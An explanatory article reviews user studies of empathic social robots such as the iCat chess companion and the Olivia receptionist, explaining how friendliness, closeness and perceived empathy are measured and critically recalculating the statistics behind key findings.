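# Empathic behaviour in social robots: what user studies show about friendliness, closeness and appropriate responses

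## What counts as empathic behaviour in a robot?

A social robot is a machine with a physical body that interacts with people by speech, expression or gesture. Some social robots also react to what people seem to feel. For example, a small robot might sit beside the board while two friends play chess. When one of them carelessly gives away her queen, the robot makes a sad face and tells her that she has played well and can still recover. Researchers use the term "empathic behaviour" for words, expressions or actions that respond to another's apparent feelings, whether or not the robot feels anything itself.

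Morgante, Susinna and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy*, describe a robot called the iCat that inferred some of a chess player's feelings, reacted to them and commented on the game. Since the mid-2000s, experimenters have tested many such robots, as well as screen agents, which are animated characters with no physical body. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017) survey this work in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* and list studies in which people found the empathic versions friendlier or more caring. How to interpret these findings depends a good deal on how one defines empathy.

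### Understanding a feeling and having one

Psychologists don't agree on a definition of empathy. Some mean cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels or thinks. Others mean affective empathy, which is having a feeling that fits another person's situation, and many require both. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened but feels nothing has only cognitive empathy. A baby who cries because another baby is crying has a fitting feeling but presumably doesn't know what is wrong, and whether this counts as empathy is disputed.

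Paiva and colleagues adopt a definition from the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who describes empathy as a process that gives a person "feelings that are more congruent with another's situation than with his own". Under this definition, the two people can feel different things. A friend who feels sorry for the chess player is empathising even if the player herself is furious. The friend's feeling also need not match the emotion the player shows. If the player hides her dismay behind a smile, someone who smiles back is only copying her expression, which researchers call mimicry, and is not responding to her situation.

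This definition understandably appeals to people who build robots. The robot beside the board has no stake in the game, so its sad face fits the player's situation better than its own. But Hoffman was describing feelings, and people have observed only the robot's facial expression. Paiva and colleagues apply the definition to machines by referring to agents that "respond emotionally", and a response can be emotional in style without the agent feeling anything.

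Some people would be content with a robot that has only cognitive empathy. In the survey reported in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, respondents asked in seven of the written answers for a machine that understands human feelings but has none of its own. One respondent did not expect an educational robot to feel pain but wanted it to understand pain and its consequences. The seven answers were about 8% of those the researchers analysed, so the survey does not show that this preference is common.

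### Behaving, seeming and having

Three claims about the chess robot are easy to confuse. The first is that it behaved empathically, which researchers could check by comparing a video of it with an agreed description of empathic behaviour. The second is that the player judged it empathic. Researchers call this perceived empathy and measure it by asking the player, usually with a questionnaire. The third is that the robot genuinely has empathy, and people disagree about what would make that true.

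Empathy, empathic behaviour and the user's perception of empathy can each occur without the others. If the robot makes a sad face while the player is looking at the board, it has behaved empathically but she hasn't perceived it. She may also read sympathy into a pause caused by a slow processor. The model of robot empathy in *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction* (2022), a review for robot designers, separates the robot's internal outcome from its outward response so that a robot could empathise without showing it.

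The same review shows how readily the claims blur. It defines a robot's empathy as the ability to recognise a person's emotions, thoughts and situation and to respond "with the purpose of eliciting a positive perception". As a brief for a designer this is sensible, since nobody wants to sell a robot that people dislike. As a definition it is odd. We do not usually think that a friend's sympathy has to aim at making us like the friend. It also brings the thing that experiments are supposed to discover, that people respond well to empathic robots, uncomfortably close to the meaning of the word. (Not all the way: a robot can aim at a good impression and fail to make one.)

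Researchers can also explicitly choose to study perceived empathy. *SENSE-7* (2025), a collection of conversations between people and language models, argues that research should centre on how users experience empathy, not on the AI's internal states. Such research is workable, but its results do not bear directly on whether the machine has empathy. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, similarly observe that designers of both hand-built systems and language models have worked on how a machine expresses empathy, not on whether it feels anything. They point out that if a robot says it is sorry you had a bad day, you could ask whether it really feels sorry. Theories of genuine empathy deal with what would have to be true for the robot to truthfully answer "yes".

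Research on people's empathy for robots is a separate subject from empathic behaviour by robots. Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, had 519 people read about a malfunctioning home robot that pleads with its owner not to erase its memories, and asked how willing they would be to reset it and how uncomfortable they would feel. *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* examines people's brain responses to pain in robots and in humans. The robot in such research need not respond to anybody's feelings, and seeing it fall over may be enough to prompt empathy.

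Reviews sometimes combine studies of people's empathy toward robots with studies of robots that show empathy to people. Morgante and colleagues set out to review people's empathy toward robots, but three of their eleven studies tested robots that show empathy, including the iCat. They separate the two groups in their results, but the total of eleven covers both. The two kinds of empathy may be connected. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) starts from the expectation that people will feel more empathy for a robot that expresses empathy to them. Testing this requires measuring what people feel for the robot rather than how empathic they think it is.

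### From a person's face to a robot's reply

Most empathic robots estimate the person's state and then choose a response. In the simplest case, a programmer writes the rules linking the two by hand. For example, if a player's position in a game has just got much worse, the robot shows a sad face and says one of several encouraging sentences. Lim and Yalçin argue that the link between state and response, more than the expressions themselves, determines what level of empathy a system can model.

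A robot can estimate what a person feels from their face, voice or words. It can also use the situation, such as the position in a chess game, which helps when people conceal their feelings. A chess position is also much easier for a computer to read than a face. The robot can reply through whatever channels its body allows, typically some of face, voice, words, gaze and gesture. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found that the most sophisticated systems combine several channels, for instance by timing facial expressions to speech. A few also used touch or the robot's distance from the person.

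In *Closing the Affective Loop*, Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026) describe a system that estimates a person's emotion and responds to it through the Misty II, a small commercial robot. The robot transcribed what the person said and looked up the words in a dictionary that scores more than 20,000 words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Meanwhile, a neural network estimated emotion from the person's face through the robot's camera. Both estimates went into the instructions for a language model, which wrote one spoken reply of no more than fifteen words and picked an emotion label for it. Another program turned the label into movements, which the robot carried out while speaking.

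The system also tracks what Pang and colleagues call the robot's own affective state. It runs the same dictionary over the robot's last reply, sorts the robot's last movements into emotional categories, and feeds the result into the next turn. This "state" is a record of what the robot has just displayed, and using it may well make the next reply more coherent. It is not a report of a feeling, and the term would mislead readers who don't know how the state is computed.

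Lim and Yalçin note that some neural networks go directly from what a person says to a reply, without explicitly estimating the person's emotion first. The empathic tone then comes from patterns in the text the network learned from, and its designers have less control over it than over a hand-written rule.

### How experimenters test these robots

Experiments usually compare an empathic robot with a control condition, a version of the robot that lacks the empathic behaviour or has a different one in its place. Participants may be randomly assigned to one version, so that those who are cheerful or already like robots don't end up mostly in one group. Alternatively, each participant meets both versions in random order. This requires fewer people because each person's responses to the two versions can be compared, but someone who has seen both is more likely to guess which answers the experimenters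 hope for.

Pang and colleagues chose the second design for a pilot study. Five people each talked to two versions of the Misty robot for five minutes. The control version used the same language model and nearly the same instructions, without the emotional estimates. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.75 for the control and 5.10 for the version with the estimates. But when participants rated directly whether the robot displayed empathy, both versions averaged 5.60. With five participants, a one-point change by one person shifts an item's average by 0.2, so small differences here are almost no evidence. Both versions were also instructed to be supportive, so the study compared two attempts at empathy and had no non-empathic control.

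Experimenters also have to decide whether participants meet the robot or watch it. In one experiment that Morgante and colleagues review, 111 people watched videos of a robot replying to somebody else's disclosure, so the researchers had to reword their questionnaire from the first person to the third. Video is cheap and shows everyone the same behaviour. But participants then judge the robot's sympathy as onlookers, and an upset person receiving that sympathy might judge it differently.

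In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator controls some or all of the robot's behaviour while the participant believes that the robot acts by itself. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) counted 24 studies that used this method and 10 that used autonomous robots. Those were studies of personality, but Paiva and colleagues report that the method is widespread in research on social agents generally. Wang and colleagues found that researchers still use it even though language models are now available, partly because the models are unreliable.

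The method lets researchers find out how people would react to an empathic robot before anyone can build one. But a human operator may be doing the first of the two steps, so a participant who says that the robot understood her may be describing the operator's understanding.

When a person controls the robot, participants' ratings also depend partly on what the operator's equipment lets them see and do. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had 25 people talk with Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face, while five operators controlled it in three ways. In the most restricted version, the operator read a transcript and pressed buttons for pre-written lines. In the freest, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset that passed their own speech, gaze and facial expressions to the robot. Participants preferred the robot in the headset version and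 had a stronger sense of being with someone. That version also had a natural human voice and unscripted conversation, so the study cannot isolate what made the difference.

People can also doubt that a robot is autonomous when it is. Pang and colleagues asked participants whether they believed that the Misty robot was fully autonomous, with no human behind the scenes. The answers averaged 4.00 for one version and 3.80 for the other, around the middle of the scale, although a computer generated every reply.

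### Why anyone expected this to work

Work on ordinary computers gave researchers a reason to expect that adults would warm to a machine that made a sad face. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass argued that people treat computers and television as they treat real people and places. Their experiments suggested, for example, that people are polite to computers and that a large face on a screen can intrude on a viewer's personal space. An early talk by Nass (1992), *Computers Are Social Actors*, gave the idea its name. It described people judging computers by rules such as that praise from others is worth more than self-praise.

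According to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, which applies the idea to robots, a few cues are enough to trigger these habits: language, interactivity, or filling a role that a human used to fill. Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. For almost all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved in a richly social way, so our brains react to social behaviour without first checking its source. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, therefore say that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, so someone can thank a machine and still, if asked, deny that it has feelings.

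For empathic robots, the argument needs one more premise, that people like those who respond to their feelings. We should then expect people to like a robot that responds to their feelings too. This reasoning doesn't assume that the robot has empathy, so if it is sound, even a robot with no feelings would get good ratings.

The evidence that people respond socially to computers is weaker than it was. In the original politeness experiment, a computer tutored people and praised its own tutoring. People then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The ten people who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while the ten who answered on the other gave it 4.5. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests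 that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers share their data and were being polite to both. Both scores are close to the original polite group's 5.6, which fits the second explanation, though a comparison across thirty years is weak evidence.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still treats the core idea as valid, with possible limits for desktop computers. A robot with a voice and a face gives far more social cues than a screen of text, so the failed replication does not necessarily apply to robots. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, however, people should feel less warmth towards empathic robots as robots become familiar. A study in which participants spend five minutes with a robot they have never met cannot test this.

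## How are friendliness, closeness and perceived empathy measured?

After a chess game with a robot, an experimenter might ask the player whether the robot was friendly, how close she felt to it, or whether it understood her. Her answers could easily differ, just as people can find a receptionist friendly without feeling close to him, or feel close to a sister who isn't friendly. Researchers have a separate questionnaire for each question, and a robot that scores well on one may not score well on the others.

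### Questions about friends and partners

Some of the questionnaires come from research on human relationships. The McGill Friendship Questionnaire, which Mendelson and Aboud published in 1999, has 30 items about how often a friend fulfils six functions: stimulating companionship, help, intimacy, reliable alliance (roughly, loyalty), self-validation (making you feel good about yourself) and emotional security. One item is "[Friend] helps me when I need it". Carepatron's *McGill Friendship Questionnaire* gives the answer scale as 0 (never) to 8 (always) and averages the answers, whereas the University of Salford's *Friendship Questionnaire* page adds up the scores for the six functions. Readers therefore need to check which method a paper used.

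Researchers adapted this questionnaire for the chess-playing iCat. Replacing "[Friend]" with "iCat" is easy, but "never" and "always" assume a shared history. After one game, a player may have needed help only twice, and she has no evidence of the robot's loyalty. She may end up rating what sort of friend the robot would make rather than how it has acted as one. The items may also no longer group into the six functions. In *Friendship functions in adolescence*, Kasik and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to Hungarian adolescents. Their analysis did not support the original structure, and they settled on a 26-item version. If the structure can fail with a new group of humans, we should not assume that it holds for a robot.

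The Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale measures closeness with a single picture question. People see seven pairs of circles labelled "self" and "other" and choose the pair that best shows the relationship. Scores run from 1 for no overlap to 7 for the most, according to SPARQTools' *Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) Scale* (2022). Aron, Aron and Smollan (1992), who devised the scale, found that it helped to predict whether romantic couples would still be together three months later. This is good evidence that the scale measures something real about couples, but it doesn't show what a score of 3 means when the "other" is a robot. *Continuous Inclusion of Other in the Self* reports that people are reluctant to give low scores on the standard scale, so someone who feels no closeness to a robot might choose 2 out of politeness.

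### Questionnaires for machines

Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues wrote the Godspeed questionnaire (2009) specifically for robots. Its likeability section has five pairs of opposites, including unfriendly–friendly, unkind–kind and awful–nice. People rate the robot from 1 to 5 on each pair, and researchers average the ratings. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found that the median robot scored 3.92 and that few robots scored low. An empathic robot can therefore score only about one point higher than the median robot.

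The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS) asks about empathy more directly. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, doubted that questionnaires about human empathy would work for machines, partly because people may not believe that a machine has emotions. They interviewed 18 experts, wrote about a hundred candidate items, and cut these to ten. Six items measure emotional responsiveness, for example "The system sympathized with me". The other four measure understanding and trust, for example "The system understood my needs". People answer by moving sliders from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), and the total is

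PETS = 0.6 × (average of the six) + 0.4 × (average of the four).

A robot with averages of 70 and 40 would therefore score 58. The discarded candidate items include "The system cared about me" and "The system showed kindness toward me", so a high score does not directly show that people felt cared for. "I trusted the system" was kept, although people can trust a calculator without finding it empathic.

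Schmidmaier and colleagues tested the scale on people who imagined using a system after hearing or watching a scenario. Empathic systems scored far higher than non-empathic ones. But in one of the final comparisons, the empathic system was a small robot that blushed and offered support during a board game, while the non-empathic one was a phone app for logging moves. A scale that distinguishes between these could still fail to distinguish between two versions of one robot. All ten items are also positively worded, which they acknowledge may raise scores. However, when 51 people repeated the ratings twelve weeks later, their scores were very similar.

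An older alternative is the Robot's Perceived Empathy (RoPE) scale, which Charrier, Rieger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Schmidmaier and colleagues describe it as having 18 items in two parts, one on whether the robot understands the person and one on how it responds. They consider most earlier measures, including RoPE, poorly validated.

In the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q), people rate how much something can think, love, get angry, smell and so on, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, sorted its 23 items into positive or neutral mental states, negative mental states, and senses. They validated it on silhouettes of people, which serve as a baseline for other things. A pictured robot averaged 2.02, 1.60 and 2.53 on the three parts,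 while the human scored above 4 on each. A dog scored higher than the human on senses. None of the items is about empathy, which people can judge separately, since someone playing chess with a robot could consistently say that it responded well to her feelings and that it cannot be sad.

Two versions of this questionnaire are in use. *Shall I Trust You?* describes an earlier one with 25 questions, each worth 0 to 2 points, in five groups, for a total of up to 50. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper but describes the 25-question version. It also reports group averages of up to 25.52, although it says that each group runs from 0 to 10, so the scale of these averages is unclear.

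Some adaptations are looser still. *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Eco-Friendly Logos on Consumers’ Green Purchase Intention* took two items from the AMS-Q to rate company logos, and used "It can make a wish" to measure hope. In Miraglia and colleagues' first analysis, the item about wishes had a weaker connection to its group than any other item had to its own. Validating a whole questionnaire does not show that each item is valid by itself, least of all when the item is used for a new purpose.

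### Do the items agree with one another?

If a questionnaire adds several items together, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the rest. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the totals).

The variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose that four people rate a robot on three items:

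| | Friendly | Kind | Pleasant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The three items have variances of 1.67, 1.00 and 1.33, which add up to 4, and the totals have a variance of 10. (These are sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of people.) So alpha = 3/2 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.9. The totals vary so much because Dev rated every item high and Ana rated none of them high. If the items were unrelated, the totals would have a variance of about 4 and alpha would be about 0.

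Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable. The likeability items had a median alpha of 0.89 in the meta-analysis, and PETS as a whole had 0.96. In the PETS sample, some people rated a sympathetic robot or assistant and others rated a plain app. This difference pushes the answers to all the items up or down together, so alpha would probably be lower among people who all met similar robots. The IOS scale has no alpha because it has only one item. Aron and colleagues instead checked whether people gave similar answers when they took it again.

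A high alpha does not show that a scale measures empathy, since five paraphrases of "I like this robot" would also have a very high alpha. It also does not show that the items measure a single thing. The 24 items that Miraglia and colleagues first tested had an alpha of 0.95 even though they fell into three groups.

### Could the difference be chance, and is it large?

Suppose the empathic robot averages 4.2 for likeability and the control averages 3.8. Even if the two versions were equally likeable, their averages would rarely be identical, because different people are in each group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions really made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. A p-value of .03 does not mean that the result has a 3% chance of being a fluke. A significant result is also weaker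 evidence if the researchers ran many tests, since twenty tests of behaviours that have no effect should produce about one significant result by chance.

A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the predicted direction. If the difference is in that direction, the one-sided test halves the p-value, so the same data can go from non-significant (p = .08) to significant (p = .04). This is defensible if the researchers chose the test in advance and would have treated any opposite result, however large, as no finding. I doubt that the second condition often holds for empathic robots, because people might well find a sympathetic robot creepy or patronising, and its designers would want to know.

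Readers can partly check a p-value by recalculating it from the number of participants and the t-value, which is the difference divided by its estimated uncertainty. Buracchio and colleagues report that people attributed more desires and intentions to an emotionally responsive robot, with p = .048. But their t-value of 1.16, with 34 participants, gives a two-sided p of about .25. Their results for the two parts of PETS stay significant when recalculated, with p-values of about .002 and .02, although the paper prints the second as .0003.

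Researchers often measure the size of a difference with Cohen's d, since a p-value does not show it. Cohen's d divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically differ. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap between averages of 4.2 and 3.8 gives a d of 0.5. About 69% of people who met the empathic robot would then rate it above the control's average, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. A d of 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the PETS validation, d was 2.12, well above the level called large, which reflects how different the systems were.

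An observed d of 0.5 gives a two-sided p of about .12 with 20 people per group and about .0005 with 100 per group. A small study can therefore easily miss a real effect, and a nonsignificant result does not show that there is no difference. The median sample in the meta-analysis of likeability was 21 people. Its discussion section includes a quoted warning that even 20 per group is too few to detect reliably that men are heavier than women.

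### When the measures disagree

Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, used several measures with the same participants. Sixty people answered nine increasingly personal questions from a Furhat robot, 20 with each of three versions. One version only asked the questions. Another also responded with fitting sounds while the person spoke, such as "oh no...". The third made these sounds and then used a language model to reflect back what the person had said and felt.

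People rated how much the robot paid attention on a four-point scale. The three versions averaged 2.45, 2.60 and 3.40, and the third scored significantly higher than either of the others. The median PETS scores were 45.6, 45.8 and 52.75, which was not a significant difference, and the median IOS score was 2 for every version. Whether empathic listening appears to work therefore depends on which measure is used. With groups of 20, the study can't rule out a real improvement on PETS, but it doesn't show that people feel closer to robots that listen well.

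### What people do

Questionnaires depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to say. Participants may answer politely or guess what the experimenters hope to find. A single rating at the end also doesn't show whether the robot was comforting at first and tactless later. Users in *SENSE-7* rated the language model's empathy after each turn, which helps show such changes but interrupts the conversation.

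Researchers can instead observe behaviour, such as where people look, how much they disclose, whether they follow the robot's advice and whether they come back. Tran and colleagues had a language model score how much information, thought and feeling each answer revealed, and compared its scores with two people's on a tenth of the answers. Buracchio and colleagues had a robot advise students about caffeine, then offered each student a drink and noted who took coffee. Return visits are particularly informative because coming back takes more time than giving a kind rating.

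Behavioural measures also need interpretation, since someone may stare at a robot because it is charming or because it is malfunctioning. Tran and colleagues found more facial "engagement" with the two more responsive robots, but the software computes this score from movements that include frowns as well as smiles. A participant could therefore score highly while describing her worst memory and wanting the robot to stop asking about it. Behavioural measures are best used alongside questionnaires, because neither alone would show that people praise a robot but never return to it.

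### Attempts to agree on a definition

Researchers disagree about what empathy in AI is, so they cannot fully settle how to measure it. In *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, Howcroft and colleagues (2026) describe a planned review of this problem in healthcare, covering both robots and chatbots. They will ask how studies define and measure empathy, what the systems do to express it, and which behaviours are common in systems people rate as more empathic. They expect to publish the results in 2027.

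Howcroft and colleagues distinguish "artificial empathy", what a system outwardly does, from "computational empathy", the processing behind it, and plan to review only the first. They will exclude research on general warmth or friendliness, and studies that collect empathy ratings without defining empathy or describing the behaviour that was supposed to convey it. These rules should make the findings easier to interpret, but the review will provide little evidence of how common such ratings are. Because studies rarely test one behaviour at a time, they will not claim that any particular behaviour causes higher ratings.

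Howcroft and colleagues also define empathy in a way that conflicts with an existing scale, PETS. They distinguish it from sympathy, which patients in earlier research described as pity without real understanding. But in PETS, agreeing with the statement "The system sympathized with me" raises a robot's empathy score.

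## Do people find an empathic robot friendlier?

The best-known evidence that people find an empathic robot friendlier comes from an experiment in which a robot watched two people play chess. The robot reacted sympathetically to one player's fortunes and behaved neutrally towards the other. The player who received sympathy tended to rate it more highly as a friend. A fairly simple calculation produced the robot's reactions, so we can follow in some detail what the players were responding to.

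### How the iCat chose its reactions

The robot was an iCat, a small desktop robot with a cat-like face. In *iCat*, Leite, Martinho and colleagues (2008) describe the model behind its reactions, which they first built for an iCat that played chess against a person. An electronic board sent each move to a computer, where a chess program scored the position as positive if the robot was ahead and negative if it was behind. When the iCat later watched two people play, the program scored the position from the perspective of the player the robot favoured.

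The score alone would be a poor guide to feelings, since someone who has been losing for half an hour is not shocked to find that she is still losing. The model therefore compares each new score with a forecast, which is a moving average of earlier ones:

gap = new score − average of recent scores.

The forecast and the gap between it and the actual score determine one of nine states, which Leite and colleagues call sensations. If the forecast was good and the actual score is even better, the state is "stronger reward". If the score falls short of a good forecast, the state is "weaker reward". Each state has its own facial animation, and the one for "stronger reward" shows excitement. In the two-player version, the state also determined a remark.

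Suppose the robot favours Marta, who is slightly ahead. Her last three scores, measured in pawns, were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so the forecast is their average, 0.8. Marta then overlooks a threat to her queen, which is worth about nine pawns, and her score drops to −7.8, a gap of −8.6 from the forecast. Because the forecast was good and the result is far worse, the model selects "weaker reward", and the iCat shows the matching face and makes the matching remark. If her opponent had lost a queen instead, Marta's score would have risen to 10.2, a gap of 9.4. The model would have selected "stronger reward", and the iCat would have looked excited.

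Between these reactions, the face in the original model shows a mood that changes more slowly, getting better or worse depending on the score. Chess scores stay close to zero for most of a game, so the model applies a logarithmic function to make small advantages visible. If nobody moves for a while, the mood fades towards neutral. The software displays the mood by blending two preset faces, one for the best possible mood and one for the worst.

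The iCat worked from the board alone, and the model in effect treated a drop in Marta's score as a drop in her mood. That will often be right, but it will be wrong if she hasn't noticed her mistake, doesn't care about the game, or gave up the queen on purpose for an attack too deep for the chess program to detect. In that last case, the iCat would look unhappy while Marta was pleased.

Leite and colleagues tested whether people could read the robot's face. They gave nine players, aged 7 to 31, three chess problems each. The iCat reacted according to the model during one problem, reacted at random during another, and showed no emotion during the third. The experimenter asked each player to judge who was winning, first from the iCat's expression and then from the player's own analysis. Players' own analyses correlated with the chess program's score at 0.93 when the iCat followed the model,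 0.68 when it showed no emotion, and 0.49 when it reacted at random.

Leite and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their p-values also look too low. For the random reactions they report p = .010, which is what a correlation of 0.485 gives with 27 answers. With nine answers, the same correlation gives a p-value of about .19. The test therefore seems to have treated several answers from each player as if they came from different people. Players also may not have analysed the board any better, because they could tell who was winning from the robot's expression without studying the position.

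### The experiment with two players

*Using Empathy to Improve Human-Robot Relationships* (Pereira, Leite and colleagues, 2012) describes a pilot study of the two-player version, which they had presented at a conference in 2010. They write that the results "suggest" that players who received empathy saw the robot "more as a friend". *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Leite, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2010) then reported an experiment with 40 participants, in which the favoured players gave higher ratings for companionship. *The influence of empathy in human-robot relations* (Leite, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of that same experiment, so these last two papers count as one study.

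The 40 participants were students, and 36 of them were men. They played each other in pairs for an hour while the iCat reacted to the game, then completed the adapted McGill Friendship Questionnaire. The researchers then excluded nine people, which left groups of 16 and 15. Dropping almost a quarter of a small sample can easily change which differences are significant.

The favoured players rated the iCat higher on stimulating companionship, reliable alliance and self-validation. The groups did not differ significantly on help or emotional security. Answers to the two intimacy items were not consistent enough to form a reliable scale, but the favoured players rated the iCat higher on both.

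This pattern fits what the robot did. An iCat that encourages you when you are losing might well provide some self-validation. It can't help much, because it doesn't suggest moves and both players can see whatever its face reveals about the position. An hour of chess also gives people little reason to turn to a robot for emotional security.

The questionnaire measures friendship, and none of its six functions directly measures whether the robot was pleasant or kind. But the result is usually summarised as people finding the robot friendlier.

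The favoured players were also not convinced that the robot understood them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement "iCat knew when I was upset" an average rating of 2.9, while the comparison group gave it 2.1. The difference is fairly large, but 2.9 is still just below the midpoint, even after an hour of sympathy from the robot. Their doubt was reasonable, since the robot was looking only at the board.

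### How strong is the result?

The Mann–Whitney test ranks all 31 players by their ratings and measures whether one group tends to rank higher. For companionship, the z-value was −1.893. The published p-values are one-sided. For this z-value, the one-sided p is about .029 and the two-sided p is about .058, just above the conventional limit of .05. The best-known finding about companionship is therefore statistically significant only if a one-sided test was appropriate.

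The two-sided test seems the better choice, since chess players often dislike comments from onlookers and might well have rated the sympathetic robot lower.

We can also use the z-value to estimate the size of the difference. One common measure is

r = |z| ÷ √N = 1.893 ÷ √31 = 0.34.

Pairing each player from one group with each player from the other gives 16 × 15 = 240 pairs. If the robot's behaviour made no difference, we would expect the favoured player to give the higher rating in about 120 of them. The z-value implies that this happened in about 168, or 70% (ignoring tied ratings). This corresponds to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7, between the levels usually called medium and large.

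An effect of that size would be useful, but the estimate is very imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval for d runs from about zero to about 1.4, so the data are consistent with empathy making anything from no difference to a very large difference to companionship. If the true effect were 0.7, an experiment of this size would produce a significant two-sided result a little less than half the time.

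The researchers also tested several functions. If the robot's behaviour had no effect on any of five functions and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, so each of the five p-values must be below .01. The companionship result is not significant after this correction, even with the one-sided p-value. For reliable alliance or self-validation to remain significant in a two-sided test, z would need an absolute value of at least 2.58. That would mean an r of at least 0.46, or the favoured player giving the higher rating in about 77% of pairs.

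Three of the five functions favoured the empathic robot, but these may be closer to one result measured three times. A player who simply likes the iCat will probably rate it higher for companionship, loyalty and much else. If the functions were independent, chance would rarely produce three significant results out of five, which would be a good argument that the correction is too harsh.

### What the other player saw

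The iCat was neutral towards the comparison player only in its remarks. Its facial expressions favoured his opponent, so it looked unhappy when he played a brilliant move and pleased when he lost a piece. Leite and colleagues call this condition "against".

This matters most for reliable alliance, the function concerned with loyalty. The robot sided with one player against the other for an hour, so we would expect the player it supported to rate it as more loyal, even if neither player thought it understood anybody's feelings.

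The groups' ratings may thus have differed because the empathy raised those given by the favoured players, or because the apparent hostility lowered those given by their opponents. A third group, watched by an iCat that took no interest in who was winning, could have distinguished between these explanations. Without one, the experiment shows at most that people prefer a robot that sides with them to one that sides with their opponent.

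Sharing the robot also had an advantage, because both players saw the same face at the same moment. A generally cheerful face therefore cannot explain why one of them rated the iCat higher. The players' experiences differed in whether the expression fitted their own situation and in the remarks the iCat addressed to them. Some of those remarks were encouraging, so praise could also explain the higher ratings.

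The result is also harder to interpret because the favoured players all had pieces of the same colour. White moves first, which gives a slight advantage, and people who are winning may feel more warmly about everything around them, including the robot. Swapping the colours in half of the games would have removed this problem.

The Mann–Whitney test also treats the players as independent, but they played in pairs, and when one wins the other usually loses. If winners tend to give high ratings and losers low ones, the difference between the groups will vary more from one experiment to the next than the test assumes, and the true p-value will be higher than the calculated one. If instead both players in a dull game tend to give low ratings, the difference will vary less, and the true p-value will be lower.

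Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment, although the same research group later took an empathic iCat into a school for five weeks. Comparisons in which the robot takes nobody's side come from studies of other robots.

### A receptionist and a lost bag

Niculescu, van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Making Social Robots More Attractive*, tested a robot receptionist called Olivia at a research institute in Singapore. They asked 28 people to imagine being a famous scientist who had just arrived from China and had left a bag containing their passport, wallet, phone and secret work documents in a taxi. Fourteen then asked an empathic version of Olivia for help, and 14 asked a non-empathic one. A hidden operator listened and played back prepared lines.

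Olivia had a fabric face that could not move, so it expressed empathy only through its voice and words. The empathic version sighed, said it was sorry, and told the visitor, "You must be very worried". It offered to call the taxi company and promised to try its best. After the call, it announced in a happy tone that the driver was on his way with the bag. When the other version heard about the lost bag, it said "Okay" and waited for the visitor to say he would like it back. It then made the same phone call and also recovered the bag.

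Niculescu and colleagues combined most of their questions into scales, such as the robot's behaviour, its social skills and the visitor's feelings. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these scales, or in how much they liked the robot, how trustworthy they found it, how much they enjoyed the interaction or how they rated its overall quality. Visitors also rated how friendly or unfriendly the robot was, and this item is not among those on which the groups differed.

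There were five such items, all rated from 1 to 7:

| | Empathic (median) | Non-empathic (median) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 6 | 5 | .039 |
| Emotional rather than rational | 6 | 4 | .002 |
| Overall impression of behaviour | 6 | 5 | .048 |
| Ease of interaction | 6 | 5 | .037 |
| Visitor felt confident | 5 | 4 | .033 |

The questionnaire had more than fifty items, so we would expect two or three significant differences by chance. The differences in the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers designed the robot to seem empathetic and emotional, and the second difference is large. The other three are less certain, and even if they are real, they may have nothing to do with empathy. A robot that offers to phone the taxi company is easier to deal with than one that says "Okay" and waits, so a visitor who gets that offer has good reason to feel more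 confident.

People could tell that the robot was more empathetic, but they did not like it significantly more. Researchers often use a difference in perceived empathy to check that the experiment worked, and then expect friendliness to follow. Here the check succeeded, but any increase in friendliness was too small to detect with 28 people.

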